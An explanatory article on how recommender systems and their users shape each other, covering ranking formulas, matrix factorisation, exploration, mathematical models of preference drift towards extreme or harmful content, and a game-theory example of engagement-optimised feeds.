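# Feedback loops between users and recommender systems that lead towards harmful content

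## How do a recommender and its users come to shape each other?

A recommender system is software that uses records of past behaviour to choose and order the items each user of a service sees. The first ones, in the 1990s, helped people manage the large number of articles, songs and videos in email lists. Recommenders now fill the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X, and suggest products on Amazon and films on Netflix. What people pick from a feed becomes training data for the software that assembles the next one, which creates a feedback loop. Critics worry that this loop can gradually lead some people towards material that harms them.

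### One session, step by step

Suppose someone who took up running last month opens a short-video app. The library holds too many videos for the software to examine each one closely, so a quick first stage selects a pool of candidates. TikTok says that for its For You feed, this pool includes only videos that have passed moderation. X (2026) says in the documentation for its published code that its candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everyone else that a similarity search matches to the user's record.

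A heavier model then estimates how the user would respond to each candidate. X's model puts out fifteen probabilities per post, among them a like, a reply, a share, a pause to look ("dwell"), a block and a report. The ranking score multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. X's documentation gives the formula for the weighted sum but not the values of the weights. Other companies use much the same formula. Pandaily reports that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, does so, and Gizmodo published a simplified version of TikTok's formula from a leaked internal document, with terms for likes, comments, playtime and whether the video plays.

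The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 10 points, a comment 20 and each expected second of viewing 0.1. A stretching tutorial has an 8% chance of a like from the runner, a 1% chance of a comment and an expected 12 seconds of viewing, so it scores 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 2.2. A clip in which an athlete shows how little she eats in a day has a 3% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a comment and an expected 20 seconds of viewing, so it scores 0.3 + 1.2 + 2.0 = 3.5. The eating clip ranks first, although the runner is less likely to like it. If only likes counted, the tutorial would rank first.

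Before showing the list to the user, TikTok replaces videos that are too similar to the ones next to them, for example because they use the same sound. It also applies other rules, such as one that keeps videos by under-16s out of the feed.

The runner watches the eating clip to the end without tapping anything. Two things now change at different speeds. First, the viewing joins the runner's history. The model takes that history as input, so the next request can return a different list even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, the model described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, takes in the last 20 interactions, 256 more that showed high engagement, and a compressed lifelong record of up to 100,000 videos.

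The model's parameters, the numbers it has learned from all users' behaviour, change a little after users act. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in a recommendation product of ByteDance, the company that built TikTok. Software pairs each logged action with the data the model used to make the recommendation, and each pair becomes a training example. Every few minutes, the live model receives updated parameters for the users and items involved. The paper draws this process as a loop from user to server to training and back to the user, and explains that updates are frequent because a person's interests can change from one minute to the next.

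Some companies are now merging the separate stages into one generative model, which produces the identifiers of videos to show much as a language model produces words. OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps in 2025. The feedback loop remains in this design. The OneRec Team points out that a model trained only on past data learns from whatever the older recommender showed, so the team adds a reward for better choices. But that reward is also learned from views, likes, comments and similar responses, and later training drops the half of sessions with the shortest play time. *TGR* (2026) describes introducing generative models one stage at a time while keeping the existing safety and business filters. On Instagram Reels, *LIGE-GR* (2026) tested scoring whole lists instead of single videos, which made neighbouring videos about 3.7% less alike. *Recommendation as Generation*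 (2026) goes furthest, with a system that generates advertising videos to fit the interests it has inferred for a user, so users' behaviour affects which items are made as well as which are shown.

### Reading taste from behaviour

Very little of this data comes from people saying what they like. Most of it is what engineers call implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as finishing a video or swiping past it quickly, that the system treats as a sign of preference. Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes users no effort to provide, but it is ambiguous. The runner may have finished the eating clip out of alarm, or while tying a shoelace. According to Douyin's public explanation, reported by Feng, its algorithms correlate behaviour with features of content "rather than understanding the content itself".

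Watching a video clearly affects what TikTok recommends, but outside researchers disagree about whether it counts more than liking or following. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) analysed viewing histories donated by TikTok users and concluded that liking and following drive personalisation. Users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for users with the least personalised feeds. This comparison is partly circular, because the method counts a video as personalised if, among other things, it shares a hashtag with one the user recently liked. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests with artificial accounts and found that watching had the strongest effect and following the second strongest. However, it ran the tests through TikTok's website, where likes may not register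 in the same way as in the app.

Collaborative filtering, the standard way to turn such signals into predictions, predicts one person's responses from other people's. In TikTok's example, if you and another user engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that you will engage with a third video from that user's history.

Matrix factorisation does this with algebra. Picture a table with a row for every user and a column for every video. A cell holds 1 if the user finished the video and 0 if the user swiped away, and nearly all cells are blank. The method gives each user *u* a short list of numbers, the vector p(u), and each video *i* a vector q(i) of the same length. Predicted liking is their dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add):

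predicted liking = p(u) · q(i)

Training looks for the vectors that minimize the squared gap between prediction and record over the filled cells, with a penalty to keep the vectors from growing too large. The trained vectors are then used to predict the blank cells. For a user at (0.9, 0.2), the predictions are 0.74 for a football video at (0.8, 0.1) and 0.27 for a chess video at (0.1, 0.9).

If the user finishes the chess video, the record is 1 and the error is 0.73. A training step then moves the user's vector towards the video's vector in proportion to that error. With a step size of one half, the user's vector becomes about (0.94, 0.53), and the prediction for any similar chess video rises from 0.27 to 0.57. The video's vector also moves towards the user's, which slightly changes what other people see. X's retrieval stage also ranks posts by the dot product of a user vector and a post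 vector, but it computes those vectors with neural networks.

### Exploration

A system that always showed the top of its list would never have offered the chess video, so its wrong estimate would not have been corrected. Recommenders therefore use exploration, which means showing items of uncertain appeal to learn from the response. Exploitation, the opposite, means showing what past behaviour already supports. 心月 (2026) describes a public online demonstration from Douyin in which dragging a "random perturbation" slider turns a uniform list into a varied one.

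Vombatkere and colleagues tried to measure the balance between exploiting and exploring for 220 real TikTok users over their first thousand videos. They labelled a video "exploit" if it matched the user's earlier behaviour in one of seven ways, such as sharing a creator with a recent video. Slightly more than half of the videos matched. When they shuffled videos between users, about 20% still matched by coincidence, so they estimate the true share at between 30% and 50%. The remaining videos count as "explore" by default, but some may match the user in ways that hashtags and creator names do not capture. The share of deliberate exploration could therefore be much smaller than the share of videos labelled this way.

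Exploration helps correct errors about a user's existing tastes, but it helps less when the feed is changing those tastes. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) object that vector models treat the user's preferences as fixed quantities to estimate. Frequent retraining lets the estimate follow the user, but the model still has no term for the effect of its own recommendations. The paper proposes modelling the user and the recommender as two coupled systems, each taking the other's output as its input. In its toy example, a user with attention span *x* receives videos of quality *q*. Watch time is *q* × *x*, and the next attention span is 0.5*x* + *q*. If quality stays at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If quality is then halved, watch time first drops to 1, as a model with a fixed user would predict. Attention span then falls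 too, bringing watch time down towards 0.5, so a third of the total loss comes from the change in the user.

### Shown, clicked, wanted, endorsed

Arguments about recommenders often confuse four things. In the runner's case, these are whether she was *shown* the eating clip, whether she *clicked* it (or watched it, in a feed that plays by itself), whether she *wanted* it at that moment, and whether she would *endorse* having it in her feed if she thought it over the next morning. A platform logs what it shows and what people do. It has to infer what they want, and unless it asks them, it has almost no evidence about what they would endorse.

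TikTok's account switches between these. In one place TikTok says the prediction score estimates how likely you are to interact with a video, and in another it says its system ranks videos by how likely you are to enjoy them. The OneRec Team writes more frankly that a "good recommendation" is much harder to define than a correct answer in mathematics. Social scientists call the inference from behaviour to desire the revealed preference assumption, and it affects research on platforms as well as the platforms themselves. It is a separate, large question how far engagement (measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time and return visits) can differ from a user's welfare.

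### Three metaphors and a loop

Public debate mostly uses three older terms. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what the system shows a user. The activist and author Eli Pariser popularised the phrase in 2011. An echo chamber is the strengthening of an existing interest or view through repeated exposure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the term to the internet in 2001. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that becomes more extreme or more concentrated on one theme. The term comes from *Alice in Wonderland*, and in the 1990s people used it for their own online investigations, with no recommender involved.

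Usage is much looser than these definitions. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and noted that writers on social media often treat "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as synonyms. The survey itself uses "filter bubble" for individuals and "echo chamber" for groups. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collected definitions of "filter bubble" so different that studies using them cannot confirm or contradict each other. For example, one study measured the share of news visits that went to sites of the opposite political slant, while another measured the average slant of YouTube's recommendations.

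They propose dropping the metaphors and measuring three variables: what people engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think, including their preferences and emotions. These form a causal loop in which engagement affects what the system shows, what people see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. Researchers can test each link separately. The scheme also exposes a gap in much of the literature, which shows that feeds are lopsided but doesn't test whether they changed anybody. It also allows for a loop that levels off, either because the recommender diversifies its lists or because friends and family have influence too.

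The algorithm directly controls only the first link, and the other two depend on psychology and circumstance. When Stray and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2023, they found some support for every link, usually with small or context-dependent effects, but no study on a real recommender that had measured all three variables consistently enough to demonstrate the whole loop. They outline a test for a suspected drift towards violent extremism, which would need software that rates how extreme each video is, a survey of sympathy for violence, and three experiments on real users lasting perhaps six months. This standard is demanding, and ethically awkward because it involves altering what people see, but it is the right one for any claim that a whole loop is at work.

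*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle more broadly as coevolution, a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. It notes that librarians and television advertisements have always influenced choices, but argues that recommenders are more pervasive, more persuasive and faster, leave a full record of suggestions and choices, and involve far more interactions. The paper sorts outcomes into four levels: the individual user, the item, the model, and the system as a whole. Separating the levels is useful because the effect at one can be the opposite of the effect at another. In online shops, for example, collaborative filtering may widen the range of things each person buys while narrowing the range that all customers buy together.

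Pedreschi and colleagues also point out that most datasets record users' choices but not the recommendations that came before them, and that outside researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their models. For one ByteDance product, Liu and colleagues put the interval at minutes. Coevolution is so far more a research programme than a theory with its own predictions. The three-link scheme describes more precisely how one person's feed drifts, but the coevolution frame is useful because it includes other people, such as creators, who make more of whatever the loop rewards.

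### When a loop does harm

Harmful content is material likely to damage the viewer or others, such as encouragement of self-harm, extreme dieting or violent extremism. The harm can depend on the viewer, as when a clip about an athlete's tiny meals bores one person but endangers another who is recovering from an eating disorder. Platforms, however, set their rules by content. TikTok removes videos that break its rules and keeps others on the platform but out of the For You feed because they do not suit a broad audience. Borderline content, which comes close to breaking the rules, can still be recommended. It is ranked mainly by how users are predicted to respond, and the published scoring formulas account for harm only indirectly, through blocks, reports and similar reactions.

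The loop is not harmful in itself. The mechanism that could bring the runner more clips about eating less also brought her stretching tutorials, and would bring a beginner at chess better lessons. Stray and colleagues note that responding to people's interests is what makes these systems useful, and Pedreschi and colleagues leave open whether recommenders amplify or dampen undesirable outcomes. Harmful sequences can also occur without a loop. Extremist groups, for example, have recruited with fixed "curricula" that escalate in the same order whatever the recruit does. A loop becomes dangerous when it leads towards content that harms the particular person in it and nothing stops it early enough. Whether this happens depends partly on mathematical conditions for drift.

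## Why would the loop drift towards an extreme instead of settling?

A thermostat is a feedback loop that settles, because it switches the heating off when the room gets too warm. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the response opposes the change. A microphone held too close to its own loudspeaker produces positive feedback, in which each sound comes back louder until the system howls. A recommender and its user can behave in either way, depending largely on how each exposure changes the user's interest. The theories differ mainly in what they assume about that change.

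### Interest that feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item at step *t* with a single number, μ_t. The item can be one video or a whole category. Positive numbers mean interest and negative numbers mean dislike. In their simulations, an S-shaped function called the sigmoid turns interest into the chance of a click:

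chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ_t))

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%.

To separate the user's part in the loop from the recommender's, the paper first supposes that the system shows the same item for ever. In the simplest case, each showing multiplies interest by a constant:

μ_(t+1) = (1 + k) μ_t

Suppose the runner's interest in clips about eating less starts at 0.1, and k is 0.05. The chance of a click starts at 52.5%, and one showing raises it to 52.6%, a change nobody would notice. After 50 showings it is about 76%, and after 100 it is almost 100%. Each showing increases the interest by the same 5%, so the increases get larger as the interest grows. For a runner who started at −0.1, the chance of a click would instead fall to about 24% after 50 showings and almost to zero after 100.

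If k is −0.05 instead, interest shrinks back towards zero and the chance of a click returns to 50%. Adding a constant *b* to each step moves the resting point to −b/k, but interest still settles there for any k between −2 and 0. If k is positive, interest keeps moving away from that point, and if k is below −2, it swings back and forth ever more widely. So in the linear model, whether interest drifts towards an extreme depends mostly on the sign of k, which Jiang and colleagues do not estimate from real users.

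Real interest is noisier than this, so they also let each change be partly random: μ_(t+1) = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t), where ξ_t is a fresh random number at each step. They define two kinds of runaway:

- **Weak degeneracy:** the distance from the starting point passes every limit sooner or later, though it may shrink again in between (lim sup |μ_t − μ_0| = ∞).
- **Strong degeneracy:** the distance grows to infinity and does not come back (lim |μ_t − μ_0| = ∞).

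Each must happen with probability 1. For several items, the distance is ‖μ_t − μ_0‖, the square root of the summed squared changes.

Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that interest fails to rise when it stands at μ. Besides a continuity condition on F, the theorem on weak degeneracy requires only that some threshold μ∘ exists for which

F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ∘, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ∘.

In words, interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising further, and interest below it always has some chance of falling further. Strong degeneracy needs two more conditions. No single step may exceed some constant *c*, and the average step f̄(μ) must point outwards by more than a fixed amount ε > 0:

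f̄(μ) > ε for all sufficiently high μ, and f̄(μ) < −ε for all sufficiently low μ.

Then interest goes to plus or minus infinity. Jiang and colleagues call such conditions "very mild". That is fair for the weak version, but the outward push in the strong version is a substantial assumption about people. Once someone likes a thing enough, each further exposure must raise the liking by at least some fixed amount on average, however strong the liking already is.

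### Five recommenders, one simulated user

Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows a user five of 100 items at each step. Clicking on an item changes the user's interest in it by δ, and ignoring it changes interest by −δ. The simulation picks each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. They compared five ways of choosing items, each over 5,000 steps and 30 runs, and ranked them by how far interests moved per step.

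| Algorithm | How it chooses | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Takes the items with the largest δ | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | Takes the items with the highest true interest at that moment | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Makes a random guess at each item's appeal, based on past clicks, and takes the highest | Third |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Tries every item once, then adds a bonus for items with few trials | Fourth |
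| Random | Ignores the user | Slowest |

The ranking mostly reflects how narrowly each algorithm concentrates exposure. In 5,000 steps, Random shows each item about 250 times, which can move a user's interest in it by at most about 2.5. An algorithm that always shows the same five items can move interest in each by up to 50. Accuracy therefore speeds up drift, because a recommender with perfect estimates of a user's interests shows the same few items every time.

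Exploration, which the first section described as a way to correct wrong estimates, can speed up drift or slow it down, depending on how much there is. The five items the user likes most at the start may happen to have a tiny δ. Oracle keeps showing them, so the user's interests move slowly. When the researchers added a little random noise to Oracle's scores, items with a larger δ occasionally entered the top five, interest in them grew, and they took over the top places, which sped up drift. As the researchers added more noise, exposure spread over more items and drift slowed down again.

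A catalogue that keeps growing can stop the drift, because the system can then limit how often it shows each item. With Random and UCB, the drift more or less stopped even when the catalogue grew more slowly than in proportion to time. Thompson sampling required proportional growth, and the two oracles drifted at every growth rate tested. These results are less reassuring if "item" means a category, because a platform can add thousands of new dieting clips a day without adding a new subject, and the user's interest in dieting then receives all the exposure.

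Jiang and colleagues' theorem on strong degeneracy implies that interest goes to infinity for only about half of their simulated items, though they write that it does so for all of them. The average change in interest is δ(2p − 1), where *p* is the chance of a click, so if δ is negative, high interest falls and low interest recovers. With δ = −0.01, interest mostly stays within 0.2 of zero and the chance of a click stays between about 45% and 55%. Such an item still counts as weakly degenerate, because random variation would eventually carry interest past any limit. But interest would take more than 10^20 showings to reach 1, where the chance of a click is 73%, so we can infer very little from weak degeneracy alone about what happens to a person within a lifetime.

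### Why matrix factorisation does not settle

In Jiang and colleagues' model, a click on one item reveals nothing about similar items. Real recommenders depend on exactly that kind of inference. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper by researchers at Harvard and Facebook, study the loop in a matrix factorisation system, where a user vector *u* and an item vector *x* give a score s = u · x. Their system works as follows:

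1. It predicts a positive reaction with probability σ(s), where σ is the sigmoid.
2. It recommends each item with probability proportional to e^(βs). With a large β it nearly always picks the top item, and with a small β it spreads its choices.
3. It records the reaction *y* (1 if positive, 0 if not) and corrects the user vector in proportion to the error, with learning rate η: u_new = u + η (y − σ(s)) x.

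The item vectors stay fixed. The key assumption concerns the user, whose true chance of reacting well differs a little from the prediction:

true chance = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity, and α is the room left for the probability to move. The "drift function" r(s) has the same sign as the score, so when the system expects a user to like or dislike an item, the user does so somewhat more than expected. With γ = 0.5, a predicted chance of 62% becomes a true chance of 79%. At a predicted 88%, the true chance is barely different from the prediction, because people with firm opinions have little room to change.

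The rest is short algebra. The average error, y − σ(s), equals γ · α · r(s). Put this into the correction and average over all items the system might recommend:

u_new = u + Σ c(x) (u · x) x

The factor c(x) collects the learning rate, the chance of recommending *x* and the other terms, all of them positive. To see whether this change lengthens the user vector, take its dot product with *u*:

u · (change) = Σ c(x) (u · x)²

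A sum of squares with positive weights cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if the user's score is zero for every item. If the items vary along every dimension of the space, that happens only when u = 0. So the only fixed point is u = 0, which describes a user for whom every prediction is 50/50. This fixed point is unstable because any other vector, however short, gets longer at every step.

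This result describes average updates and doesn't give the growth rate, which Kalimeris and colleagues call an open question. Growth should slow sharply at high scores, because the lean almost vanishes there. Their simulations used 100,000 artificial items, as well as film ratings from MovieLens and song ratings from Yahoo. User vectors lengthened in every simulation. Predicted reactions moved towards 0 or 1, and the small group of items that best matched the initial vector ended up with nearly all the recommendations.

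### A bridge to rare items

Kalimeris and colleagues tested whether users are protected when harmful material is a tiny share of a catalogue, as platforms often say it is. They simulated catalogues in which problematic items made up 1%, 0.75%, 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.1% of the total. The chance of recommending a problematic item kept rising in every case.

Ordinary items lead the system towards the extreme. At first the user vector is short, so the system chooses almost evenly and nearly everything it shows is ordinary. Some ordinary items point in the same direction as the problematic ones. The user reacts to them slightly better than the system predicted, and the correction lengthens the vector in that direction. This raises the scores of problematic items that the user has never seen. In the runner's case, watching clips about training diets could raise the scores of clips about hardly eating.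 Kalimeris and colleagues call such ordinary items a "bridge", and suggest that on a real platform they would be borderline material.

A rough calculation shows why the rarity of problematic items does little to keep them out of the feed. Suppose that all ordinary items have the same score and problematic items score higher by Δ. The system then picks any one problematic item e^(βΔ) times as often as any one ordinary item. If problematic items are 1% of the catalogue, they fill half the feed once e^(βΔ) reaches 99, or βΔ = 4.6. If they are 0.1%, βΔ must reach 6.9. Making problematic items ten times rarer therefore raises the required Δ by only half, and the actual Δ grows in proportion to the length of the user vector.

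However, the design makes this outcome likely. The simulation places problematic items in one corner of the space, with high values on every feature, and starts with users whose vectors point towards that corner, so they would like those items most from the beginning. This shows that a system can find rare harmful material for people already inclined towards it, but not that an average user ends up with such material.

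### Do users really lean further each time?

The proof depends on the sign of the lean. If users react exactly as predicted (γ = 0), the average change is zero at every position of the vector. If they react slightly *less* well than predicted to things they are supposed to like, perhaps from boredom, every sign in the sum flips and, with small steps, the vector shrinks towards zero. Kalimeris and colleagues do not measure the lean, but justify their assumption by intuition (someone who enjoyed an article may want more like it) and by similar functions in models of political opinion. They describe the lean as slight, but the sensitivity used in most of their plots produces the jump from 62% to 79% above.

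Other researchers make different assumptions about how users respond to what they see. Dean and colleagues compare the published models. In some, users' tastes stay fixed. In others, users move towards what they see, away from it, or in either direction depending on whether they already agree with it. Each assumption is plausible for some person and some subject.

Boredom is the most familiar reason for a loop to settle. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, start from psychological evidence that people enjoy many goods less with repetition. In their model, an option's expected reward falls each time in a row that the system picks it, and recovers towards its initial level during a break. If every option has the same fixed rates of decline and recovery, the best policy is to show whatever is most enjoyable at the moment. The system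 shows the favourite until another option becomes more enjoyable, and returns to the favourite later. Varying the feed then helps even a recommender that optimises only for engagement.

But people may tire of a clip without tiring of its subject, and platforms have an almost endless supply of new clips on any subject. Boredom could also make things worse if someone who is tired of mild material starts to want something stronger. The rebounding bandits model can't represent this kind of escalation, because it assumes people tire of each option separately.

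A second stabilising force is people's attachment to their initial views. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) draws on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people adjust to outside influence but always give some weight to the views they started with. Unlike most of the assumptions here, this one has considerable empirical support, though it comes from studies of how people influence each other rather than studies of feeds.

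An anchor to the user's starting opinion can stop the drift before it reaches an extreme. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes an opinion *x* between 0 and 1 that moves a fraction of the way towards each recommended item. The recommender shows content at 1 if *x* is above 0.5, and at 0 otherwise. Someone who starts at 0.55 and moves a tenth of the way each time reaches 0.84 after ten steps and approaches 1, while someone who starts at 0.45 approaches 0. With an equally strong pull back to the starting opinion, the person who began at 0.55 still moves a long way, but settles at 0.775, halfway between 0.55 and 1.

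*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) proves a similar result for a network of users and creators. Opinions reach a steady state in which users who keep engaging with one creator have moved towards that creator's opinion. How far they move depends on how stubborn they are and on the strength of their social ties, which counteract the recommendations.

### Settling in the wrong place

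Whether a loop settles and whether it is safe are different questions, as the model in Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, makes clear. Tastes and items are arrows of length 1, so nothing can grow to infinity. After each recommendation *q*, the taste *p* turns towards an item the person likes, or away from one the person dislikes:

p_new ∝ p + η (p · q) q

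The symbol ∝ means the result is scaled back to length 1. If the system keeps repeating one item that the person likes even slightly, the person's taste converges on it. With η = 0.1 and an initial match of 0.3 (where 1 is a perfect match), the match rises to 0.63 after ten showings and to 0.96 after 25.

A recommender can therefore get high ratings easily, without finding what a person likes best. It can pick any item the person likes even slightly, and recommending it repeatedly will make them like it more. When there are fewer items than people, individual tastes converge on the nearest available items. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse", and distinguish it from polarisation, in which a whole population moves to two opposite poles.

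They also show that a recommender can avoid this drift. Showing someone only the item closest to their initial taste still shifts that taste, unless the match is perfect. A random mixture of items on different sides of the initial taste can keep it nearly where it was, because the items' opposing influences balance. The proof assumes that the catalogue is varied enough and that the user's sensitivity declines over time. The system also has to learn the initial taste without changing it too much.

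The harm depends more on where a user's interest settles than on whether it can grow without limit. In Jiang and colleagues' model, an interest of 5 already means a 99.3% chance of a click, so further growth barely changes what the user does. A strong interest in extreme dieting is therefore as dangerous if it levels off as if it keeps growing.

### When the platform's goal undoes a stable user

The models so far mostly focus on the user's behaviour. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) examines the effect of the platform's objective, in a model where users are attached to their inner beliefs and influence one another. Opinions in this model always converge if the recommender doesn't steer them. When it does, it chooses the slant of its content to minimise a penalty over an infinite future. The penalty falls as engagement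 rises, and it grows with extreme opinions, departures from users' undisturbed views, and heavy use of recommendations.

For one user and one topic, with the undisturbed opinion at zero and the smaller terms left out, the cost at each moment is

a·x² − e·x·u + b·u²

where *x* is the opinion, *u* the slant of the recommendations (not the user vector of the previous model), *e* the reward for engagement, and *a* and *b* the penalties. This is positive for every combination of *x* and *u*, except zero for both, exactly when e² < 4ab. With a = b = 1, the limit for *e* is 2. Suppose the platform sets it at 3. Then x = u = 1 costs −1, and x = u = 10 costs −100, so the objective improves as opinions and recommendations become more extreme together.

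Crossing this limit removes a guarantee of stability, but opinions do not necessarily grow without bound. Mariano and Frasca construct five examples of what can go wrong. In one, the optimal policy makes opinions grow without bound. In another, policies can get ever closer to the best possible score, but none reaches it. The paper uses no data from users, and its measure of engagement, opinion times slant, assumes that people with stronger opinions engage more. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* reports the same pattern in an earlier model of a single user, where more extreme opinions increased engagement and the recommender made opinions more extreme. If strong opinions do raise engagement, even firmly anchored users can become unstable once a platform gives engagement too much weight relative to everything else.

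De Pasquale and colleagues add random recommendations to their opinion model to counter polarisation, and find that polarisation and engagement fall together. Opinions then stay short of 0 and 1, but can remain close to them. If a fifth of recommendations are random, someone who leans towards 1 still ends up fluctuating around 0.9.

### Narrowing without a change of taste

Simulations based on real records usually measure how narrow the feed or the user's consumption becomes, and this narrowing can happen without any of the psychology above. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) repeatedly recommended films to simulated MovieLens users and retrained the model after each round. They measured diversity as the average distance between films in a space of 1,128 descriptive tags. It fell from 6.75 before the simulation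 to 6.30 by the tenth round, a drop of about 7%, and continued to fall. The simulated users watched everything the system suggested and gave exactly the ratings it predicted. Their tastes could neither counteract the narrowing nor add to it, so it came from the model learning from its own output, which makes it a filter bubble but not an echo chamber by the definitions used here.

In a more realistic test, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening with eight recommenders, retrained monthly. The simulations varied, between 0% and 100%, the share of users' choices that came from recommendations. The paradox in the title is the contrast, noted earlier, between broader individual and narrower collective consumption.

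Over the two years, each person's consumption became less varied at every level of recommendation use. At the end of that period, however, heavier use generally went with more varied individual consumption, clearly on Last.fm and only mildly on Amazon, where it also went with more concentrated demand overall. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from looking only at the end, and that the feedback loop reduces diversity over time.

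The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. Consumption narrowed even in the runs where nobody followed the recommender. Users who chose for themselves picked from a list made up of 40% popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% unfamiliar items, so habit was enough to narrow their choices. The recommender may add to this, but the simulation does not show that it causes the narrowing. Concentration across all users rose more and more slowly and appeared to be levelling off, which is evidence against it rising without limit. Neither simulation measures whether the items people narrow down to are extreme or harmful.

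### Why harmful items in particular?

None of this mathematics singles out harm. For drift to favour harmful items, they need some advantage over harmless ones.

The scoring itself may give extreme items an advantage, because a dot product cannot represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. Suppose a feature measures how strict a clip is about food, with 0.3 for a sensible meal plan and 0.9 for the athlete's tiny meals. If the runner's value on that feature is 1, the scores are 0.3 and 0.9, and with β = 1 the system recommends the tiny meals 1.8 times as often as the meal plan. If her value grows to 5, it recommends them 20 times as often. Even if she wanted more meal plans, the most extreme item always scores highest on that feature. Item vectors of equal length weaken this effect, and neural ranking models can learn that someone prefers a moderate amount if the data contain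 enough evidence of it.

Harmful items could also change interest faster. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the items with the largest δ gained most from a recommender that could identify them. If material about self-harm or extremism has an unusually strong effect on susceptible people, it would have a large δ for them, and the same recommender would concentrate on it even if it had no representation of harm. Whether real recommenders gain from steering users this way is a separate question. The simulation assigns δ at random, so it is not evidence that harmful items have large values.

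The best-known claim comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* in November 2018 that, according to the company's research, people engage more on average with content the closer it gets to breaking the platform's rules. He added that this happens wherever the company draws the line, and even when people say afterwards that they dislike the content. If he is right, stricter rules alone would change which content gets the most engagement, but a system that ranks by engagement would still tend to move towards the most extreme content the rules permit.

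Zuckerberg's claim is somewhat credible because he had access to better data than any outside researcher, and the admission was awkward for a company that earned its money from engagement. But the post illustrates the claim with a curve that has no numbers, and it includes no sample, method or effect size. The claim also describes an average over all content, so the pattern may not hold for content about eating disorders or self-harm, where most people may swipe away and a few may watch everything.

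The claim also describes a slope at one moment, not drift over time. People can respond strongly to borderline posts for years without their appetite for them growing. Their feeds would still fill with such posts, because the ranking follows responses regardless of why people respond. De Pasquale and colleagues caution that people sometimes engage with content because it offends or enrages them, which their model leaves out. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, consuming disliked content moves a person's taste further away from it. A recommender that counted angry comments as a success would keep showing that content, so the person's feed and taste would move in opposite directions.

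Kalimeris and colleagues report that when Facebook showed fewer videos with borderline nudity to users who had been seeing a lot of them, those users' overall interaction with content rose slightly. This is still compatible with Zuckerberg's curve, because a single borderline clip can draw more response than the clips around it even if seeing many of them makes people less active. A model that learns only from the response to each clip would not account for that drop in activity.

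## How can users and platform each act reasonably and still produce harm?

A ranking that increases engagement with each clip can thus leave people less active overall, which hurts both the company and its users. This can happen even if nobody is careless or greedy. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why.

The interaction can be modeled as a game between one viewer and one platform. The viewer wants something enjoyable or useful from her time. She knows roughly how a session left her feeling, but she never sees the feeds the platform could have shown her instead. She chooses whether to open the app, what to watch and when to stop. The platform wants attention it can sell to advertisers. It records how long she watches and what she taps, but not how she feels, and it decides how to rank what she is shown.

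### Two feeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the platform can show her one of two feeds and that staying off the app is worth 0 to her.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 30 | 50 |
| Worth to her each day | 3 | 1 |
| Days before she leaves | 365 | 180 |
| Minutes over the year | 10,950 | 9,000 |
| Worth to her over the year | 1,095 | 180 |

A platform that judges by today's minutes picks B. The viewer still opens the app, because B gives her a value of 1, staying away gives her 0, and nobody is offering her A. Each side takes the better of the options it can see, yet over the year A would have given the platform 1,950 more minutes and the viewer about six times as much value.

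A somewhat longer test would not reveal the mistake. After two weeks B leads by 700 minutes to 420, and on the day she leaves it leads by 9,000 to 5,400. A catches up only on day 300. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that the experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. Companies also compare users who receive new features with a group that does not, usually over six to twelve months, long enough to catch some but not all losses of this kind.

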